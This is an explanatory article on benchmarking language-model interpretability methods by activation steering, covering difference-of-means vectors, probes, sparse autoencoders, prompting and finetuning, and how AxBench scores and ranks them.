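# Benchmarking interpretability methods by how well they steer language models

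## What is steering, and which methods are being compared?

Interpretability research on language models tries to establish which numbers inside a model represent which concepts, and how those numbers affect the text it produces. Steering means changing a model's output towards a chosen concept or behaviour, and activation steering does this by editing the internal numbers while the model runs. Steering has become a test of interpretability because a researcher who claims to have found where a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge should be able to edit that representation and make the model write about the bridge. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve methods this way. Several later papers dispute its results, so the definitions below follow *AXBENCH* wherever usage differs.

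### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, accordingly write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

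Steering of any kind works by shifting these factors.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Wu and colleagues used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, usually a few thousand numbers long, called the activation and written h here. The layer computes something from h and adds the result to h, so the next layer receives h + layer(h). Researchers call each token's running sum the residual stream. Whatever an experimenter adds at layer 10 stays in the sum that later layers read, unless one of them cancels it.

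Information flows only forwards through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" must be the same in both, because the model hasn't yet processed the words that settle the meaning. A concept can therefore appear in the activations some tokens after the word a reader would associate with it, so every method needs a rule for which tokens to read.

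Nearly all the methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. According to the related superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the linear hypothesis is somewhat contested. If it fails for some concept, no method will find a single direction that steers that concept well.

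### Steering as an edit during generation

The best-known example is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity that appears when the model processes a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. They amplified this pattern without changing the model's weights or giving it hidden instructions about the bridge. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

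In symbols, an experimenter picks a layer and replaces h with an edited version Φ(h) while the model generates. The simplest edit is activation addition:

Φ(h) = h + αw

Here w is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Wu and colleagues scale most of their vectors to length one and set α to a steering factor times the concept's largest activation in a reference dataset. A factor of 1 therefore steers about as strongly as the concept's strongest natural occurrence in that dataset. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) adds to the definition of steering that the edit should be minimal and the text should stay coherent.

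Steering is older than today's language models, according to a historical appendix by Wu and colleagues. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers noticed that directions among word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems used for words, seemed to encode meaningful concepts. In 2016, Larsen and colleagues subtracted average activations in an image network to obtain "attribute vectors" for visual traits and used them to steer an image generator. The method then spread through computer vision. Subramani and colleagues brought the term "steering vector" to text generation in 2022, using vectors trained to make a given output likely. In 2023, others steered a maze-solving agent. From late that year, interpretability researchers interested in AI safety began steering language models, and often returned to simply subtracting averages. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders as a source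 of steering vectors in 2024.

### Vectors from texts about a named concept

Difference-of-means (DiffMean) starts from two piles of text, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The experimenter runs the model over both, averages the activations in each pile and subtracts:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Three tokens from texts about the Golden Gate Bridge have the activations (9, 2), (1, 8) and (5, 5), with mean (5, 5). Three tokens from other texts have (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 1), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector w = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h · w now serves as a detector, since the bridge tokens all score 7.0 and the others score 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0.

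A token from a cake recipe has activation (4, −1), which scores 1.6. Steering it by adding 5w, that is (3, 4), gives (7, 3), which scores 6.6, close to the bridge texts. Adding 20w would instead give (16, 15), far from everything in either pile, and the layers above would have to process a vector that ordinary text does not produce.

The resulting vector also depends on which responses are used. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma, the model they meant to steer. The subtraction may therefore pick up other differences between the two models' prose as well as the concept. Methods with the same name also differ in how they compute the vector. Wu and colleagues average over all tokens, whereas *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026)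 computes a separate vector for every layer and token position and then selects one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) calls the same subtraction contrastive activation addition and uses a single prompt per concept.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only the pile with the concept. After subtracting the mean of that pile, it finds the unit vector along which the activations vary most:

w = the unit vector that maximises Σ (w · (h⁺ − mean(h⁺)))²

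This formula doesn't use texts without the concept, so the direction it finds may not separate them from texts with the concept. In the toy example, the three bridge tokens spread out along (0.8, −0.6), which is exactly perpendicular to the DiffMean vector. The bridge tokens and the other tokens have the same mean score along this direction, 1.0. The direction might separate texts on bridge engineering from texts on bridge tourism, but it would not separate texts about bridges from texts about cakes.

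Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies the same analysis to differences. It sorts the activations into random pairs, computes for each pair

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

and takes the direction along which these unit-length differences vary most. If half of the tokens come from texts with the concept, about half of the pairs will mix the two piles, and their differences will tend to point along the concept direction, forwards or backwards. That is the hope, at least. Any other large source of variation, such as topic or grammar, competes for the top place. Wu and colleagues draw the pairs without looking at the labels, and they found no significant difference, for PCA or for LAT, between using the whole training set and using only the texts with the concept.

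A linear probe is a classifier. It turns the dot product into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h · w))

and training adjusts w until p is high on tokens from texts with the concept and low on the rest. More exactly, it minimises the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 for a text with the concept and 0 otherwise. Every token inherits the label of its text, even an "of" or a "the". The experimenter then adds the trained w to activations just like a DiffMean vector, although training never tested what adding it would do to the output.

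The supervised steering vector (SSV) trains on exactly that effect. Its edit is Φ(h) = h + w, and gradient descent looks for the w that makes responses containing the concept most probable:

maximise Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x; with h replaced by h + w)

Here, x is the instruction and yₜ is the t-th token of a response that shows the concept. The formula uses no texts without the concept, but each training step must backpropagate through the language model, so fitting an SSV takes more compute than a subtraction. Wu and colleagues left the vector's length unconstrained because they found an SSV of length one hard to steer with.

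LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning) leaves the model's weights frozen and trains an edit that changes activations only along a few learned directions. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses only one direction and trains it jointly to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so a change in behavior doesn't prove that the chosen direction matters. *Steering Awareness* therefore includes a control, a random vector scaled to the same length as the DiffMean vector. A method that does no better than this control hasn't shown that its direction matters.

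### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with no named concept at all. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained the ones behind the Golden Gate demonstration on residual-stream activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder rebuilds the original from them:

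zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Feature i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which detects it, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which the reconstruction ĥ contains in proportion to zᵢ. ReLU sets negative values to zero; bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other penalises active features, so most zᵢ end up at zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, yet all three averaged fewer than 300 active features per token. They explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

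One of the live features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges, monuments and nearby attractions. Templeton and colleagues found it by looking at the texts on which it was active, without having specified the concept in advance.

For the Gemma models, experimenters mostly use Gemma Scope, a public collection of trained SAEs. These differ from Anthropic's in two details. A function called JumpReLU keeps a feature's value only when it is above a learned threshold, and the penalty counts active features rather than summing their sizes. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to think of an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. This view helps when comparing SAEs with other methods, because the difference is then whether the labels are known.

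### Adding a feature or clamping it

Once someone has picked a feature, there are two common ways to steer with it. One is to treat its decoder direction d like any other steering vector and add it:

Φ(h) = h + αd

The other is clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used. The experimenter runs the encoder, overwrites the activation z of the chosen feature with a fixed value α, and runs the decoder. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, the experimenter also records the error h − ĥ beforehand and adds it back at the end. Written out, most of this cancels:

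Φ(h) = ĥ + (α − z)d + (h − ĥ) = h + (α − z)d

Clamping is thus addition in which the amount added depends on how active the feature already is at each token. With a target of 20, clamping adds 20d where the activation is 0, adds 5d where it is 15, and subtracts 5d where it is 25. Plain addition would add 20d in all three cases.

Arad and colleagues describe a similar variant that behaves differently, so "SAE steering" can refer to different interventions in different papers. They raise the feature's activation by a multiple of the largest feature activation on the prompt, then pass on the decoder's output. Their formula has no error term, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct drops out of the model's computation, and even a steering factor of zero changes the output.

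Studies have not settled how much the choice between addition and clamping matters. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept, relevance and fluency, Wu and colleagues measured averages of 0.165 for addition and 0.088 for clamping. The gap was wide at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.177 against 0.063) but narrow at layer 31 of the larger one (0.140 against 0.120). Oddly, they also report that very small clamping values affected the model much as very large ones did. A possible cause is that their printed formula takes z before the activation function, where it can be far below zero, so raising it to even a small positive target can be a large change. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp with z taken after the threshold, where it cannot be negative, and reach much higher scores. But they also choose their features differently, so the two results do not isolate the effect of clamping.

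### Prompting and finetuning

Most people who want a model to talk about a bridge will ask it to. In the prompt baseline of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini receives the name of a concept and writes an instruction for the model under test, which the experimenters place before the user's request. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, the instruction is that the model must always incorporate the concept of baseball, and the user's request is "Write a poem". The instruction alters the model's activations only in the way that any other text would.

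Full finetuning continues the model's training on responses that contain the concept, and can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 4 trains 16,000 numbers instead of four million. Wu and colleagues trained both on the same 72 concept-containing responses used for the steering methods and discarded the 72 without the concept. They ran full finetuning on only 20 concepts because it required so much compute.

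### Concepts named beforehand and concepts found afterwards

DiffMean, the linear probe, SSV and ReFT-r1 are supervised methods. Someone names a concept and collects examples of it, and the method produces one vector for that concept. Wu and colleagues also count PCA and LAT as supervised, which is a little generous because neither formula uses the labels in its data, though both still need texts collected for the concept. An SAE doesn't need texts collected for each concept. It is trained on a great many activations from general text and produces thousands or millions of numbered directions, most of which no human has examined.

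SAE features are labelled only after the SAE has been trained. For Gemma Scope, language models wrote a short description of each feature, and the website Neuronpedia publishes them. Someone who wants to steer towards the Golden Gate Bridge searches these descriptions and hopes that the best match is accurate and that a feature which responds to the bridge in the input will also produce it in the output. If steering fails, it is hard to tell whether the SAE has no good direction for the bridge or has one with a misleading description. A DiffMean vector requires no such search, because the examples used to compute it fix the concept from the start.

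An obvious remedy is to use the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best separates the two groups. Wu and colleagues test this variant as SAE-A. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to user-assigned tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, while Arad and colleagues screen features by how they change the model's next-token probabilities, which requires no labelled text. These approaches test slightly different things. When labels are used to select the feature, the comparison is between a vector fitted freely to the examples and the best entry in a fixed dictionary, rather than between supervised and unsupervised methods. The freely fitted vector has an advantage, at least in fitting the examples.

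The costs are also hard to compare. Wu and colleagues estimate that 144 training examples for a concept cost about $0.008, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. Training an SAE costs much more, but it happens once per layer and covers every feature in the dictionary. Adding a new concept is cheap for supervised methods but requires retraining an SAE that lacks it.

An SAE may find concepts that nobody thought to look for, while supervised methods can only find concepts that someone has already named. A benchmark that starts with a list of concepts and tests one vector for each doesn't measure this benefit.

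## Why test an explanation by the control it gives?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't mark the findings of an interpretability method right or wrong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find those features, so the training objective is only a substitute for the real goal. Researchers therefore rely on three main kinds of indirect evidence: how well the SAE reproduces the model's activations, whether a feature's written label predicts when the feature is active, and whether editing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the label suggests.

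### Reconstruction and sparsity

SAE training penalises reconstruction error and active features, so these two quantities are the easiest to report. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs. They express reconstruction in terms of the model's own predictions. They run the model normally, then with an activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, then with the activation set to zero. Each time they record the loss H, the average of −log p for the token that actually came next. The score is

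loss recovered = (H_reconstructed − H_zero) / (H_normal − H_zero)

If the three losses were 2.0 for the normal run, 2.6 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the SAE would recover (2.6 − 8.0) / (2.0 − 8.0) = 0.9 of the loss.

A low reconstruction score counts against any explanation built on the SAE, because the dictionary is missing much of what the model uses. A high score is weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many features, only one of them active at a time, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each as its own entry but would teach a researcher nothing. They call good reconstruction at a given sparsity "necessary but not sufficient", and their results support this. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in nested dictionaries, came fifth of seven designs on loss recovered when fewer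 than 100 features were active per token, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Reconstruction also can't rank an SAE against a DiffMean vector, which doesn't reconstruct anything.

### Labels that predict activity

To test a label, Karvonen and colleagues first have an LLM judge write one for a feature from texts that activate it. The judge then gets new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the label to predict which ones activate it. The share of correct predictions is the automated interpretability score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a score of 0.84 for one Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across five random seeds.

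Labels therefore carry information about the inputs, but random texts make the test rather easy. The label "animals" would score well for a feature that responds only to dogs, because few random texts mention any animal. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count a label as strongly supported only if it also passes tests with hard negatives, which are texts that nearly fit the description. Even then, the label describes only when the feature is active, not what the rest of the model does with the feature.

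### Edits that change behaviour

Interventions address this gap. One of the eight measures, RAVEL, tests whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians, French. The experimenters encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy selected feature values from Tokyo to Paris, and let the model continue the text. Training determines which features to copy, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's labels. The final score averages a cause score, for making the intended change, and an isolation score, for leaving other facts unchanged. Across Chanin's five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score but only 0.001 for the final score. The isolation score must therefore have fallen when the cause score rose, which suggests that the runs differed mainly in how they balanced making the intended change against avoiding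 unintended ones.

A measure can involve editing and still be unsound. Two other SAEBench measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, set chosen features to zero and record the effect on linear probes instead of on the model's text. With 500 features zeroed, Chanin found that both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also ran a check on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which made it possible to measure true SAE quality. Spurious Correlation Removal became negatively correlated with that quality when it zeroed many features. Chanin advises against using either measure. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language and a real model, so Chanin couldn't check them on artificial activations.

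### The case for intervention

An explanation of a feature is a claim about the model, so if a direction represents yoga, it should do so whichever texts a researcher examines. But labels are based on particular texts. Jørgensen and Hansen cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to identify it. A label may therefore reflect a quirk of its dataset, and held-out texts from the same dataset can share that quirk.

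If the label is right and later layers use the feature accordingly, raising the feature should make the model write about yoga. The experimenter can raise it while keeping the prompt and the weights fixed, so any systematic difference in the output comes from the edit. An accident in the labelling data could produce a convincing label, but it is unlikely to make the model write about yoga when the feature is raised. A successful edit is therefore causal evidence, which a correlation between labels and activity can't provide.

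Jørgensen and Hansen go further and write that successful steering would confirm what one may consider the "ground truth" label. The premises don't quite support this, because they establish that the edit makes the model write about yoga, but not that the model relies on the same direction when it writes about yoga without the edit.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, which doesn't depend on this last step. They treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability, since people often want explanations in order to remove a bias or make a model safer. On this view, an explanation that gives no control fails part of its purpose, even if it is true. They also argue, on practical grounds, that interpretability methods are hard to compare directly because they express their findings as tokens, probe outputs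 or labelled features, whereas their effects on the model's text can be measured on one scale.

### Two early comparisons

Makelov and colleagues tested all three kinds of evidence on one small task in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had already identified which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, solve this task. Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which comes first. For each value v of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a supervised feature u_v similar to a DiffMean vector, but subtracted the mean over all prompts.

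To change Mary into Anna, the edit subtracts u_Mary and adds u_Anna. The reference edit replaces the whole activation with the one from a prompt that contains the other name. The supervised edits led to the same next token as the reference at least 80% of the time, except for edits to the repeated name, where the unedited model already agreed with the reference in most cases.

For SAEs, a search picked the few features whose removal or addition brought the activation closest to the reference, without using their labels. SAEs trained on this task's prompts could switch the order of the names with two to six features, but had little success changing the non-repeated name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 features or more, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs with random decoder directions. Both kinds of SAE contained many features that matched a simple description of the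 prompt, so having features with good labels did not guarantee good control. However, Makelov and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the SAEs thoroughly.

Bhalla and colleagues tested edits on open-ended text generation in four models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They chose ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 prompts that leave room for any of them, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared within 30 generated tokens. To compare methods at equal strength, they measured the size of each edit relative to the length of the original activation, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. They used Llama-3.1-8B to rate the text's coherence.

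Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs, probes, steering vectors and two lenses. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to see which tokens score highest. The tuned lens applies a learned linear transformation first. Both are normally used to read activations, so the researchers added an approximate inverse that turns a raised token score into an edited activation. The two lenses succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while the text stayed nearly as coherent as unedited text. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits, even though every probe had classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy. Prompting beat every method on the instruction-tuned models.

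These numbers favour the lenses somewhat, because a lens feature is a token and the test looks for a word. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make the models write in French, because there was no token to raise. They describe the simple topics as the easiest setting, meant to give a kind of upper bound. Results on harder concepts were erratic, and one edited model produced the claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim". The models are old now, and the rankings may not carry over to current ones. The faults they found in the explanations are of more lasting interest. For instance, the label "references to coffee" looked fine on an SAE feature until someone tried to steer with it. The feature sometimes turned out to encode beans, so raising it produced text about coffee only some of the time.

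### Do better labels mean better steering?

If features with accurate labels usually also gave good control, researchers could run only the less demanding test. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for this link across 90 SAEs, covering three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score averaged over 100 of its features. An LLM judge rated steering on *AXBENCH*'s scale from 0 to 2.

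They then took every pair of SAEs and noted whether the one with the better interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the result. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

They found τ = 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of that agreement may come from the feature descriptions. The judge compares the steered text with a feature's description, so a wrong description can lower both the interpretability score and the steering score.

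The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 at about 520 active features and −0.05 at about 820, but with only 15 SAEs in each group, neither value is distinguishable from zero. These results compare averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the features with the best labels within one SAE are the ones that steer.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features by their effect on the model's predictions. They amplified one feature and measured how much this changed the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. Keeping the features that caused large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Since they tried several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, part of the gain may come from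 choosing after seeing the scores.

They conclude that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after this selection. However, they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection (τ = −0.069, with an interval that includes zero), not with how well it steers afterward. An SAE whose steering score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 100%, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gains only 50%, even though it steers better both before and after. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection. The weak positive correlation of 0.298 is the sounder result, and it is too weak for a label score to replace a steering test.

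### When steering and explanation come apart

A vector can produce the right behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small numerical example. Suppose an activation has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the later layers compute h₂ + h₃. Prompt A gives the activation (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. Prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. h₁ differs between the prompts, but the later layers don't use it. h₂ could change the output, but it is zero for both prompts. Only h₃ accounts for the difference in output.

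Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. It detects the difference between the prompts, since h · v is √2 for A and 0 for B. It also controls the output. Giving B the same component along v as A yields

h_B + v (v · (h_A − h_B)) = (1, 1, 0)

and the output becomes 1, just as for A. A researcher who had tested both detection and control would probably conclude that v is where the model represents the difference. But the edit picked up its signal from h₁, which does nothing, and wrote it into h₂, which is normally silent, while h₃ never changed. Editing h₁ and h₂ separately would expose the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that trained SAEs generally fail like this. A supervised steering vector seems more exposed, because its training looks for any direction that makes the desired text likely, whether or not the model ordinarily uses it.

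Bhalla and colleagues found a related ambiguity in real models. Edits with SAEs were nearly perpendicular to those with the lenses, even on topics where both methods succeeded. If quite different directions can make a model write about yoga, success with one doesn't show that it is the model's representation of yoga.

Prompting shows even more plainly that control doesn't require understanding. Anyone can ask a model to write about yoga without knowing anything about its activations. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that comparing other methods with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is only to produce text about yoga, there is no reason to prefer an SAE that does it worse. But the prompt's score is little help in judging whether an SAE feature represents yoga, because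 the prompt doesn't rely on any interpretation of that feature.

A failed intervention is ambiguous too. The label may be right, but the experimenter may have chosen a bad strength, or the concept may occupy several features, so that editing one has little effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a model can have redundant pathways, so removing a feature it uses may change nothing because another pathway carries the same information.

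Some true explanations aren't about a concept that one could add. In the task with Mary and John, the accepted account is that some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to ignore that name and copy the remaining one. Adding a vector for "Mary" would make the model answer "Mary" whether or not that account is correct. Makelov and colleagues tested parts of the account by editing chosen groups of heads and comparing each result with the effect of a real change in the prompt.

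## How does AxBench score steering, and what did it find?

Wu and colleagues divided AxBench into one track for concept detection and one for steering. The steering track measures whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated request without spoiling the answer. In their summary for lay readers, they describe steering as getting a model to talk about a topic or avoid it, but the original track only tests getting a model to talk about one.

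### From a concept to a steered answer

The track has four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each has its own list of 500 concepts, taken from the published descriptions of SAE features at that layer, so every concept comes with an SAE feature that supposedly represents it.

1. Methods that need training data learn the concept from its 144 example responses, half with the concept and half without, or from part of them. The SAE feature needs no further training.
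2. The experimenters draw ten requests from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions for testing chat models. They don't match the requests to the concept.
3. The steered model answers each request in at most 128 tokens, which is a paragraph or so. For methods with an adjustable strength, it answers once at each of several strengths.
4. An LLM judge gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, and a formula combines them into an overall score.
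5. The answers to five of the requests determine which strength to use. The method's reported score comes from the other five.

The prompt baseline is tested the same way, except that an instruction written by GPT-4o-mini replaces the vector. Each method's score in one setting is based on 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 concepts. The four settings together require 10,000 answers and 30,000 ratings per method, which only an automatic judge could supply at a reasonable cost. The preprint reports no comparison of these ratings with human ones.

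Steps 3 and 5 make the test stricter than a demonstration like *Golden Gate Claude*. An experimenter who tries many strengths and shows only the best answers can make almost any vector look good. AxBench tests the chosen strength on requests that weren't used to choose it. However, the supervised methods have already trained on examples of the concept being tested.

### Three ratings and one score

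The judge rates the concept, the instruction and the fluency separately. A concept rating of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 means the text includes it clearly and naturally. The fluency ratings, from lowest to highest, mean that the text is unnatural, has noticeable errors, or reads well.

The instruction rating depends only on whether the answer is on the topic of the request, not on whether it is informative. If the request is for a way to remove a coffee stain, useless advice about coffee stains can get a 2. A method could therefore damage the model's knowledge or reasoning without losing points, as long as the text stayed fluent and on topic.

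The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which Jørgensen and Hansen write out as

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With 2, 1 and 1, it is 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Three ratings of 1 give a score of 1, and three ratings of 2 give the maximum of 2. If any rating is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is defined as 0, which is the value the formula approaches as one rating shrinks towards zero.

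Suppose the concept is lighthouses and the request is about the coffee stain. The invented answers and ratings below illustrate the rule.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice with a natural comparison to a lighthouse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good advice with a lighthouse awkwardly tacked on | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Clumsy text about lighthouses that touches on stains | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
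| Good advice with no lighthouse | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| The word "lighthouse" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Under an ordinary mean, a method that did nothing would score about 1.33, since the unsteered model usually answers fluently and on topic. That would tie with the clumsy text about lighthouses, which at least contains the concept. The harmonic mean gives 0 to the method that did nothing, and also to one that steers so strongly that the model only repeats one word. To score above 0, a method needs a steering strength between these extremes, if there is one that works.

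The rule also gives far more points for including a concept at all than for then developing it fully. If the other two ratings are 2, raising the concept rating from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. A method that mentions the concept awkwardly in every otherwise good answer therefore averages 1.5, while one that includes it perfectly in half its answers and omits it from the rest averages 1.0. That preference may be right for a product that has to mention something every time, but it's less obvious that the awkward mentions are better evidence that a direction represents lighthouses.

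A score of zero also hides how an answer failed. A fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets the same score as gibberish, though an experimenter would want to fix these two failures in opposite ways. The experimenter can tell them apart using the three average ratings, but can't calculate the overall score from those averages. The method that includes lighthouses perfectly in half its answers has average ratings of 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5, while the average of its actual scores is 1.0. AxBench combines the ratings for each answer before averaging, so a method gets no credit for showing the concept in one answer and fluency in another.

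### The results

The table gives the overall scores that Wu and colleagues report. The last column shows each method's win rate against the SAE, averaged over the settings. To compute this rate, they compared the method's score on every concept with the SAE's score on that concept and counted a tie as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
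|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not run | not run | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
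| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | (reference) |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SSV | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting has the highest average score, and there is a wide gap between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean. The methods above the gap are prompting and those trained to produce the desired responses. The SAE and the vectors computed from activations alone are below it. SSV is also below the gap, although its training should place it in the upper group.

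Each answer scores either 0 or something from 1 to 2, so if a method's average is m, the share of its answers that score above 0 must lie between m/2 and m. That share is 8–17% for the SAE, 12–24% for DiffMean, 27–54% for ReFT-r1 and 45–89% for prompting. The SAE's average of 0.165 therefore means that at least five out of six answers got a zero for concept, relevance or fluency, not that the SAE steered every answer slightly.

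These failures are also spread unevenly over the concepts, which can be inferred from SSV's average score of 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller model. A concept's score is the mean of five answers, and a single answer above zero gives the concept at least 0.2, so an average of 0.001 over 500 concepts leaves room for at most three concepts with any score above zero. Yet SSV's win rate against the SAE there was 32.0%. Almost all of this must come from ties at zero, each counted as half a win, so the SAE also scored 0 on roughly 64% of the concepts, meaning that the chosen feature did nothing useful in any of the five answers. On the remaining 36%, the SAE worked some of the time and averaged about 0.42.

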